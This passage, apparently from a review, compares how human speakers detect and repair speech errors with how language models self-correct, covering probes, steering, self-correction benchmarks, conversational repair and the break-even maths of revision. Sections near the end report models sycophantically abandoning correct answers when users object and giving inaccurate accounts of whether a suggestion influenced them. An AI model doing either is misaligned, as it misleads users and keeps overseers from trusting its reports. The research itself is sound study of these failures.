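Nozari and Roelofs also disagree about how speakers could compare whole words. Comparing a selected "cat" with a perceived "cat" seems to require two entries for the word, one for speaking and one for understanding. Nozari knows of no evidence for duplicate word entries, although there is some evidence for separate sets of speech sounds. Roelofs avoids duplicate entries by checking the recognised word against the concept the speaker selected. Nozari objects that activation must then travel from the word to its output sounds, across to the input sounds and back to the word, which seems slow when more direct feedback within production could serve the same purpose.

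Roelofs's evidence against conflict monitoring comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, the frontal brain region that Nozari, Dell and Schwartz thought most likely to detect conflict. In one of his imaging studies, the region was more active when a distractor was neutral than when it agreed with the right response, although neither should create conflict. Todorović, Anton and colleagues (2024), in *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production*, scanned 24 French speakers as they pronounced invented syllables, half of them with sound combinations that French does not use. The anterior cingulate responded to spoken errors, but not to the extra difficulty of correctly pronounced unfamiliar syllables. These findings are evidence against locating the monitor in the anterior cingulate, but much weaker evidence against the idea that word production generates a usable warning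 signal.

### Forward models and altered feedback

In the same French study, Crus I, a part of the cerebellum, responded both to spoken errors and to difficult syllables that were said correctly. Many researchers think the cerebellum uses a forward model to predict the results of the body's own actions. A speaker can find errors by comparing the prediction with the actual result or with the goal.

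Frank Guenther's DIVA model shows how this could work for articulation. To say a syllable, the speaker activates stored motor commands together with targets for how the syllable should sound and how the mouth should feel. As the syllable comes out, the model compares the actual sound with the target. A mapping called an inverse model translates any difference in sound into a movement of the tongue or jaw. This correction adjusts the movement in progress and updates the stored commands for next time.

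DIVA can detect an error only after some movement. Gregory Hickok's model adds an earlier check. In it, choosing a word activates the word's motor plan and its auditory target, and the motor plan then suppresses the matching target. If the speaker has activated the wrong plan, the right target remains active, and that activity is the error signal.

Experimenters can test the comparison by altering speakers' voices before they hear them. Sreedhar and Daliri (2026), in *The complex impact of auditory error direction, magnitude, and exposure*, had 30 people say "hep", "head" and "heck" into a microphone and hear themselves through earphones about 18 milliseconds later. On some trials a computer shifted the vowel towards the one in "hat". While still saying the vowel, speakers moved it towards the one in "hit", which partly cancelled the shift. Such corrections typically begin 100 to 200 milliseconds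 after the altered sound arrives. Early in the experiment, people corrected a larger share of a small shift than of a large one. A single altered word also changed how people began the next word, as expected if errors update the stored commands.

One result doesn't fit a simple subtraction of target from outcome. On other trials the computer shifted the vowel at right angles to the first direction, outside the range of the speaker's normal vowels. People still moved their speech towards the vowel in "hit", although this did not cancel the error. Sreedhar and Daliri suggest that the brain favours certain movements even when they do not fully correct an error.

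All of this concerns the sound of speech the speaker has already begun to produce. Tian and Poeppel found that the auditory cortex responds when people merely imagine articulating a syllable, which suggests that prediction can occur before speech. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that it is very hard to imagine saying "ba" without imagining the sound, so the response may not be a prediction. Neither kind of experiment shows how someone would notice that they had chosen "goat" instead of "sheep".

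Nozari argued in 2020 that no single monitor can do all this work. She proposed that forward models suit controlling sounds, conflict suits selecting words, and comprehension suits broader questions such as whether a listener will understand. Her 2025 review, *Monitoring, control and repair in word production*, continues this approach, combining psycholinguistic research with research on speech movements and general theories of action. Such a division of labour is plausible, but how speakers catch a wrong word before saying it is still disputed, because the best evidence for conflict comes from errors that patients had already said aloud.

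### Close contests between tokens

A language model produces a measure of competition every time it computes token probabilities. The simplest is the margin between the two most likely tokens. Entropy takes all the candidates into account:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and only two tokens are likely to come next. Invented probabilities for these tokens illustrate how the measures behave, including the conflict formula, which here uses probabilities instead of activations.

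| Case | Canberra | Sydney | Margin | Point conflict | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Near tie | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.00 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

All three measures pick out the near tie, but none separates the first case from the last. With random sampling, the program may also pick "Sydney" in the first case, where it has a 3% chance. This is the machine error most like a slip of the tongue, and a program can flag it by checking the probability of the token it picked.

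Token entropy also rises when a model has several ways to say the same thing. A model may give similar probabilities to "Canberra" and "It's" as the first word, even if both answers would name the same city. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating entropy over the groups. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a random right one. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and ordinary entropy 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. The simulated speech monitor would score about 0.97 on this scale, but all of its errors came from noise.

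A probe looks further inside the model. It is a small classifier that reads the hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its token probabilities. Researchers take statements or answers already marked right or wrong, record the hidden state h for each, and adjust the classifier until it predicts the marks. In its simplest form the prediction is:

P(wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

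where w and b are the numbers that the classifier learns. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, classified true and false sentences with 71 to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. Later probes work during generation. Oscar Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On the model Llama-3.3-70B their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy.

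These figures show that hidden states carry information about errors that the output probabilities partly miss, but not that the model uses this information. The probe is separate from the model and was trained on answers that people or programs had marked as right or wrong. Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024) also found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes trained on one kind of question often did poorly on others, so there may be no general error signal.

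Some methods act on uncertainty before the answer is complete. FLARE, which Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model draft its next sentence. If any token falls below a set probability, the program uses the draft to search for documents, and the model writes the sentence again with those documents in its context. This resembles a speaker who delays a word when candidate words conflict strongly, but the speaker only waits for one candidate to become stronger than the others, whereas FLARE brings in external feedback.

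### Why confident errors escape

A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.97. The margin is wide, entropy is low, and FLARE never starts a search. Sampling ten answers gives "Sydney" nearly every time, so semantic entropy is also close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their method to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and exclude errors that a model makes consistently.

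Probes have a better chance of detecting an error, because a hidden state may contain signs of one that have little effect on the next token, such as the unfamiliarity of a name. But if a model has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as it learns facts, the hidden states for the two may look alike, leaving the probe no difference to detect.

A conflict monitor misses a low-conflict slip for the same reason, as when "dog" beats "cat" by 0.10 to 0.02. A speaker who meant CAT can still catch that slip by listening to what they said. A false belief, however, also goes unnoticed on re-reading, and only outside information could reveal it.

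### Restarts under steering

Researchers can test whether internal signals play a part in self-correction by disturbing a model's hidden states as it generates text. Activation steering does this by adding a chosen direction to these states, which pushes the text towards a topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and school subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability.

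Restarts were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and did better than its first attempt in about half of those. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many separate features, to look for features connected with the restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that did not. These features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of answers with a restart as in answers without one, and their activity began to change before the words of correction appeared. Setting them to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features of similar strength did not reduce successful corrections.

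Off-topic text can cause a restart even without steering, so restarts during steering do not by themselves show that the model detects a disturbance inside the network. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had led to a restart and placed them at the start of the model's answer in new, unsteered runs. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2 to 3% of the matched steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded.

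The rise in the 26 features may therefore reflect the model processing the off-topic words already in its context, which would make the features part of a re-reading check. Roelofs's objection to the aphasia data applies here too, because a correction made after an error appears in the output can't show that an internal signal caught it. Also, only about half of the features were more active on off-topic text, and the rest were less active on it.

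The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering was still on. McKenzie and colleagues had a steered model continue from different starting texts and scored the continuations for relevance. The average score was 8.7 with no starting text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the steering, or the correction may simply be more effective context than the ordinary passage.

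It is also easy to make a model restart more often without making its corrections more successful, so a higher restart rate does not necessarily mean better error detection. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but its corrections succeeded about as often as before. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

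### A word placed in the model's mouth

The steering study does not show whether a model can use a record of its earlier internal state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) by keeping the visible text the same and changing the hidden states. A Claude model had to respond to a sentence with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word as the model's response, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it.

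The model usually answered that the word was an accident. Anyone reading the exchange could see that "bread" was out of place, so this answer alone is not evidence of an internal check. Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the model's internal pattern for "bread" to its hidden states at a point before the inserted word. The model now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect.

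The visible text was identical, so the change in the answer must have come from the hidden states. In Lind's experiment with Swedish speakers, people often took a substituted word for their own after hearing it in their own voice. The Claude model did so mainly when its earlier hidden states had been altered to match the word. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking a trace of what it had been about to say. A simpler explanation is that the added pattern made "bread" seem relevant, much as an earlier mention of baking would have. Both explanations involve information that was not in the text, but only in the first does the model compare the word with what it had intended to say.

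Lindsey's result is therefore better evidence for internal checking than the restarts are, though it concerns a different ability. The model gave its judgement only when asked, after the word was in place, and Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable. The experiment doesn't show that a model uses such a trace to catch its own errors while writing.

Much simpler systems can also be trained to compare their intended output with their actual output. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small agents to cooperate by sending each other single tokens. When the environment echoed an agent's message back to it, the agents learned to detect mismatches between the message they had meant to send and the one they received. This ability depended on the echo. A language model also has an echo, because its own earlier tokens are part of its input.

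## Who notices the error and who repairs it

A listener may catch an error that the speaker misses. Listeners often know the right word, but they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. Many language models need this outside help more than people do, because they miss errors in their own text that they correct when the same errors are presented as someone else's.

### Starting a repair and making it

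The standard account of how people divide this work comes from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They analysed recordings of everyday talk and chose "repair" over "correction" because speakers also rephrase things that contain no error. One man began "the bell r-" and restarted with "the doorbell rang."

People start a repair by signalling that something needs fixing, and make it by supplying the fix. Suppose Anna tells Ben, "Her train gets in on Tuesday," when she means Thursday. Anna has the first chance to start a repair, within the sentence ("on Tues- on Thursday"), and another in the short pause afterwards ("Thursday, I mean"). Ben can then ask, "Tuesday?", and Anna may answer, "Sorry, Thursday." If Ben instead says, "I'll pick her up," Anna can still correct herself in her next turn. People rarely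 start a repair after that.

Ben can choose among prompts that differ in how precisely they locate the trouble. "Huh?" doesn't locate it at all. "When?" and "She gets in on what?" both pick out the day. "On Tuesday?" repeats the doubtful words, and "You mean Thursday?" offers a replacement for Anna to accept or reject.

Either person can start a repair and either can make it, which gives four combinations. Each has a rough counterpart in the use of language models.

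| Who starts it | Who makes it | Anna and Ben | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Anna: "on Tues- on Thursday" | The model writes "54, no, 56" |
| Speaker | Listener | Anna: "on, uh, what day was it?" Ben: "Thursday" | The model looks up a date it lacks |
| Listener | Speaker | Ben: "Tuesday?" Anna: "Sorry, Thursday" | A test fails and the model rewrites its program |
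| Listener | Listener | Ben: "No, Thursday" | The user supplies the right answer |

According to Schegloff and colleagues, the speaker gets the first chances to start a repair, and when a listener starts one, the speaker usually still completes it. They call this ordering of opportunities a "preference", but the term does not refer to what anyone wants.

Some of the best evidence that listeners leave correction to the speaker comes from cases where they know the right word but don't say it. In one recording, a boy counting aloud in a game went from six to eleven, then eight, nine and ten. The other children let him finish before one of them asked, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeated the mistake, and he said "seven" only after a second child asked, "Eleven?" Both children who questioned him obviously knew which number came after six, but neither said it. Listeners also tend to wait a moment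 after the speaker has finished, which gives the speaker another chance to correct the error.

Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they often hedge, as when someone responded to another person's identification of a bird call with "Quail, I think." People tend to hear such corrections as disagreement. Correction by others seems more frequent between parents and children, and Schegloff and colleagues suggest that it serves people who are still learning to monitor themselves.

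They argued from transcribed examples and not from counts. The examples show convincingly that listeners hold back, but not how often they do.

### Listener prompts in twelve languages

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) later counted cases of other-initiated repair, which begins when a listener signals a problem, in informal conversations between friends and relatives. The sample covered 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. The 48.5 hours of video contained 2,053 cases, or one every 1.4 minutes.

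Three kinds of prompt made up the great majority of cases in every language, averaging 92%. In an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener doesn't specify the problem. In a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of what the speaker said. In a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

People generally used the most specific prompt they could. The estimated chance that a prompt would be open, like "Huh?", was 39% when there was no special source of difficulty, 78% when there had been noise, and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. If the first prompt did not resolve the problem, the next was usually more specific. A specific prompt takes more effort from the listener but less from the speaker, who can just say yes to "She had a boy?" but typically has to repeat the whole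 sentence after "Huh?"

The study shows that listeners in very different societies routinely prompt speakers to make repairs in conversation. It counted only repairs that listeners started, so it cannot show how much more often speakers start their own.

### The same error in the model's own text

In conversation, the speaker gets the first chance to catch an error, but many language models make poor use of it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by placing the same error in two positions. In the first, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model has to continue from an answer that already reads "The answer is 3." In the second, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. The two versions use the same words and differ only in chat role, the label that marks text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the developer's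 instructions).

Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. On trivial questions like 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of its "own." Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The blind spot would be zero if the model were equally accurate in both cases.

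The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The tests also included school mathematics problems with planted errors and harder problems with real errors from language models. The models could fix the errors in a user's message, so they evidently had the necessary knowledge.

However, the two conditions also differ in whether the model has to continue. It can stop after completing its own answer, but it has to write something after receiving a message. In Anna and Ben's terms, the first condition tests the pause after Anna's sentence and the second tests Ben's turn. Tsui acknowledges that this design cannot separate the role from the position in the conversation.

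Tsui also tried changing the model's hidden states instead of its input. Activation steering pushed these states along the average difference between the two conditions, towards the state the model has when reading a user's error. On the school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 1.9% of its own errors without steering and 25.8% with it, compared with 65.2% of the user's errors. A random push of the same size had no effect. The difference in hidden states therefore affects recovery, but because it is measured between those same two conditions, it too may reflect both role and position.

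Adding the word "Wait" after the error was simpler and worked better. It reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though it barely moved the hidden states along Tsui's direction. Apparently the models could correct themselves but seldom started to. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, most of which contain no words like "wait" or "however" to introduce a correction.

The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, which the model might never make itself, so it is not the share of a model's own errors that it could have caught. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented these to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may well be unable to recognise the remaining 90% or so, whoever the errors are attributed to, like the false beliefs that remain after re-reading.

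Models that reason at length showed little or no blind spot. Most leading models now do this, so the failure has probably become less common. A related problem, leniency toward their own output, may last longer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models, including reasoning models, rate the same output as more correct when it is labeled as theirs.

### Moving a wrong claim to another role

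Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the label more directly in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, because the model in their experiment always had a new message to answer. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning on a task and kept only the tasks on which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any errors.

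In the first of five conditions, the wrong claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other four, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, in a user message beginning with "Wait," in the result of a calculator tool, or in a block marked "memory" in the system's text. The instruction to audit was the same in all five.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of model and type of task, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one kind of copy significantly raised the share of answers that explicitly rejected the claim. The significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations still showed an effect after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. In the other combinations, the models already flagged most errors without a copy, so there was less room for improvement.

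These gains are in explicitly flagging errors, which is different from getting the answer right. Chen and colleagues checked two models' final answers to arithmetic problems. The table gives percentages.

| Where the wrong claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama-3.3-70B: flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 17 | 77 | 0 | 70 |
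| Also in a user message with "Wait" | 40 | 80 | 57 | 73 |
| Also in a plain user message | 43 | 87 | 60 | 80 |
| Also in a tool result | 43 | 77 | 3 | 87 |
| Also in system memory | 70 | 80 | 87 | 57 |

None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Llama-3.3-70B flagged the most errors when the claim was in memory, yet it gave the fewest right answers in that condition. With 30 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Even without a copy, both models usually reached the right answer by recalculating the step, without mentioning that the earlier version was wrong.

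Flagging the error still helps a user who reads the reasoning or a program that reuses one of its steps. But most of the extra flags did not count as new hits among the four outcomes of a check, because the final answer was already right.

Chen and colleagues think the models lacked a definite object to reject, and several controls support this explanation. When told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 3% of the wrong claims, fewer than with the ordinary instruction. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, so the extra copy alone does not explain the 70% rate for memory. Putting the copy between brackets or simple tags, with no new role, gave rates of 33 to 40%.

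What the tag suggests about the text seems to matter at least as much as the formal role. When Chen and colleagues kept the copy in the system's text but replaced the tag "memory" with a nonsense word, Qwen2.5-72B flagged only 30%. With the tag "retrieved", it flagged 63%.

The copied claim works much like Ben's "Tuesday?", which singles out one thing for Anna to reconsider, while the general warning is closer to "Huh?" But Ben has to notice the error himself, whereas the experimenters chose the wrong claim and copied it for the model. Finding that claim in a long piece of reasoning is a separate problem. Every copied claim was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100% for flagging, and the main experiment does not show how often the same treatment would make a model reject a correct claim.

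### What external feedback adds

External feedback is information from outside the model about its answer, such as a test result or a retrieved document. Moving a claim to another role adds none, since the model already had the claim. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that models could usually revise an answer when they had reliable feedback, but were poor at producing that feedback themselves.

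"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" found no sound evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improved its answers on general tasks. Some apparent successes depended on the experimental design. Reflexion used the correct answers to give the model feedback. In some tests of Self-Refine, the model got worse instructions for its first draft than for its revision, which explained part of the improvement. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time.

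CRITIC, which Zhibin Gou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses tools to give a language model information it lacks. The model drafts an answer and checks it with a suitable tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It then writes a critique based on the result, revises the answer, and can repeat the cycle. Kamoi and colleagues count the CRITIC paper among the studies in which correction without outside information failed to help or made answers worse.

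Suppose a model writes a program that averages a list of numbers by adding them up and dividing by how many there are. A testing tool runs the program on an empty list, and the program stops with an error message about a division by zero on line 3. The model adds a rule for empty lists, and the program passes. The tool prompted the repair and the model made it, just as speakers usually make the repair when a listener prompts them. If the message had been only "test failed," the model would have had to find the fault itself.

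A search can also expose a false belief, such as the one about Sydney, that re-reading would miss. But tools can miss errors too. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case that nobody tested, and a search can return a page with the same mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues also warn that such comparisons can overstate the benefit of self-correction. If a model is allowed to use a search engine only while revising, the improvement may come from the search rather than the correction, because the model could have searched before its first answer. Running code is a fairer test, since the model has to write a program before it can run one.

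The survey describes models that received feedback through prompts in 2024 or earlier. It notes that large-scale training could teach self-correction, and developers have since used such training much more.

### When a model knows the right answer

Reliable feedback does not guarantee a repair. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) on five sets of questions in mathematics, logic and common sense. When a model gave a wrong answer, they showed it the right answer and its original reasoning, then had it write a hint that would help it solve the problem without revealing the answer. The model had to rewrite any hint that gave the answer away. It then tried the question again with only the hint to help.

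Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4%. This is a small gain, given that the models retried only answers already identified as wrong and so could not spoil a right one. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or strayed from the problem.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't correct itself after seeing the answer is unlikely to do so without it. Their result is better evidence about models' ability to explain errors than about their ability to correct them in general. A model may fail to say where its reasoning went wrong and still solve the problem by starting over, as the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment often did. The result also applies only to small models. Still, it shows that noticing an error is not enough, because these models made few repairs even though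 they didn't have to notice the errors themselves.

### Giving up a correct answer

Users can also start a repair by raising a false alarm. For example, a model might correctly answer that 7 × 8 is 56, then apologise and change its answer to 54 when the user replies, "I don't think that's right."

Early chatbots often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) told models that their correct answers seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their answer than when they judged the answer and counterargument side by side. As in the blind-spot experiments, the effect of the same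 content depended on where it appeared.

When Ben asks "Tuesday?", Anna can answer "Yes, Tuesday" if the train does arrive that day. Schegloff and colleagues give real examples, including a caller who asked "As a teacher?" and heard simply "Yes." A listener who prompts a speaker this way is asking them to check what they said, and usually leaves them to decide whether to change it. A model that changes its answer just because a user asks "Are you sure?" is treating a request to check as a correction.

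An objection is still evidence, and ignoring it would also be a mistake. How much it should count depends on how often the user objects to wrong answers and how often to right ones. By Bayes' rule:

P(right | objection) = p × b ÷ (p × b + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the chance, before the objection, that the answer is right, a is the chance that the user objects to a wrong answer, and b is the chance that the user objects to a right one. Suppose p is 0.9, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.06), or 60%. The model should check its work, but keep the answer if it finds no fault. An expert who almost never objects to right answers would have a much smaller b, so the model should take that expert's objection more seriously.

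Recent models seem harder to sway, at least by a bare suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions in which the user suggested an answer. Wrong suggestions changed 0.6 to 5.9% of answers to trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8% of answers to questions about common misconceptions. The paper did not test objections to an answer the model had already given, which may well have a different effect.

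The models also gave unreliable explanations of their answers. GPT-5 mini reported that the suggestion had influenced it in 71% of the cases where it had, but also in 65% of the cases where it had not. A user therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether it reconsidered the question or just followed the suggestion.

Instructions can make a model much more likely to accept errors it is able to catch. In a further test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a wrong claim from the memory block only 3.3% of the time on arithmetic problems it could solve. When they added an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%.

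### Asking the user what they meant

A model is also a listener, and the user's words may be unclear. Suppose someone with two subscriptions tells an assistant to "cancel my subscription." The assistant can guess which one they mean, or it can start a repair by asking. If it guesses wrong, rereading its work may not reveal the error, because the cancellation will match its understanding of the request.

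People ask such questions often, as the rate of one prompt every 1.4 minutes suggests. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models, and found that the models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification. One likely reason is that developers have often trained models on ratings of single replies, and a rater may well prefer a reply that answers immediately over one that asks a question.

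That comparison shows that earlier models asked too few questions, but not whether the models of late 2026 ask when they should. Counting questions wouldn't settle this either, because a model that asks about everything will catch every misunderstanding but annoy its users. A fair test would mix ambiguous requests with ones whose meaning is clear from context, and count both the missing questions and the needless ones.

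A clarifying question is also easier to answer when it names the options. "The newspaper or the gym?" takes one word to answer and shows that the assistant has found both subscriptions, whereas "Could you clarify?" leaves the user to work out what was unclear.

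## Deciding when a revision is worth making

Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how often it fixes wrong answers, how often it spoils correct ones, and how often the first answer was already right. When most first answers are right, revision has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. After one round, accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h. Subtracting p gives the net gain:

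Net gain = (1 − p)h − pf

This is positive only if

h ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and revision fixes 40% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. Revision would fix 4 answers and spoil 4.5, a small net loss, because h ÷ f is 8 and the rule requires more than 9. If the model initially got only 60 questions right, the same rates would fix 16 answers and spoil 3.

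Put another way, revision helps only while accuracy is below h ÷ (h + f), which is 89% in this example. If both rates stay the same, repeated revision moves accuracy towards that level, whether it starts above or below. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the accuracy after t rounds as

Acc_t = U − α^t (U − Acc_0)

where U is the level at which accuracy settles and α determines how fast it gets there. With constant rates, U is h ÷ (h + f) and α is 1 − h − f. Yang and colleagues report that measurements from a single round predict the later rounds closely.

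### Rechecking a word after choosing it

In a simulation of speech by Burgess and Nozari, a network selects the most active word at time step 20 but continues processing until step 25. If a different word is most active by then, it replaces the first. When noise puts "dog" ahead of "cat", "cat" has often overtaken it a few steps later, because the concept CAT keeps sending activation to "cat". The speaker doesn't have to plan the word again, which would explain why some repairs begin without a pause after the speaker breaks off the error.

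The network chose the right word 97.8% of the time, so it would make about 219 errors in 10,000 words. Burgess and Nozari tested the recheck with and without a threshold. With the threshold, the second word replaced the first only if conflict (how close the top two candidates were) was high when the network chose the first. They report the two rates, from which the totals for 10,000 words can be calculated.

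| Rule for replacing the word | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors fixed | Correct words spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the recheck gives a different word | 76% | 1.8% | 166 | 176 |
| Only if conflict was also high | 62% | 0.7% | 136 | 68 |

Without the threshold, the recheck does slightly more harm than good, even though it fixes three quarters of the errors. At this error rate, h ÷ f has to exceed about 45 for the recheck to help. The ratio is 42 without the threshold and 89 with it.

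Burgess and Nozari chose a threshold that put the hit rate within the 50 to 65% range found in recordings of speech, so the match with human hit rates is not independent evidence for the model. They had no human false-alarm rate to compare with the model's. The network also makes more errors than people do. Alderete's podcast recordings imply a rate of one error per 120 words. At that rate, h ÷ f would have to exceed 119 for revisions to improve accuracy, and even the version with the threshold would lose accuracy.

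### More repairs where errors are likelier

Speakers correct a larger share of their errors where errors are more frequent. In an experiment by Nozari, Martin and McCloskey, people watched cartoons and described them in sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window." The two objects were related in meaning, and naming one thing makes it harder to name a related thing soon afterwards. People made more errors on the second object than on the first, and corrected a larger share of them.

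The break-even rule suggests why this would be useful. When p falls, p ÷ (1 − p) falls too, so a speaker can accept more false alarms in exchange for more hits. But the basic simulation does not behave this way. It repaired 62% of errors on the first object and 59% on the second.

Burgess and Nozari therefore added a control loop. It keeps a running average of conflict, x, for each position in the sentence and compares it with 3.42, the network's average over a long period of practice. If conflict is above normal, the loop strengthens the input from the intended concept before the recheck:

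Boost = a ÷ (1 + exp(−b(x − 3.42)))

In ordinary terms, the speaker pays more attention to what they mean to say. With this loop, the network repaired more errors on the second object, as people did. Many values of a and b increased repairs, but only a steep curve, with b at about 70 or more, made the increase as large as in the human data. At that steepness the loop is almost a switch, off when conflict is below normal and fully on when it is above.

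Burgess and Nozari chose these values to fit a single experiment, and a speaker could get the same increase by lowering the conflict threshold. A lower threshold should produce more false alarms, while a stronger signal from the intended concept should produce fewer. Researchers cannot tell from recordings which explanation is right because false alarms in speech are so hard to identify.

### Revising with and without the answer key

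*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) is a major source of the belief that language models cannot correct their own reasoning. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice questions about common sense, from 75.8% to 41.8%.

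Earlier studies had reported gains with much the same prompts because they stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the answer key. This sets f to zero, so any hit raises accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used the key this way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Using the key this way would improve even random guessing on four-option questions, from 25% with one guess to 58% (1 − 0.75³) with up to three.

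*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) objected that prompts such as "find problems" push models to change their answers. Every model it tested improved with neutral wording and a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time. Wording clearly affects the result, but Llama-2 still got worse when Huang and colleagues used a fairly neutral prompt, which asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct. Its accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 41.5% after two rounds. The stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in their sample of 200.

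### Counting both kinds of change

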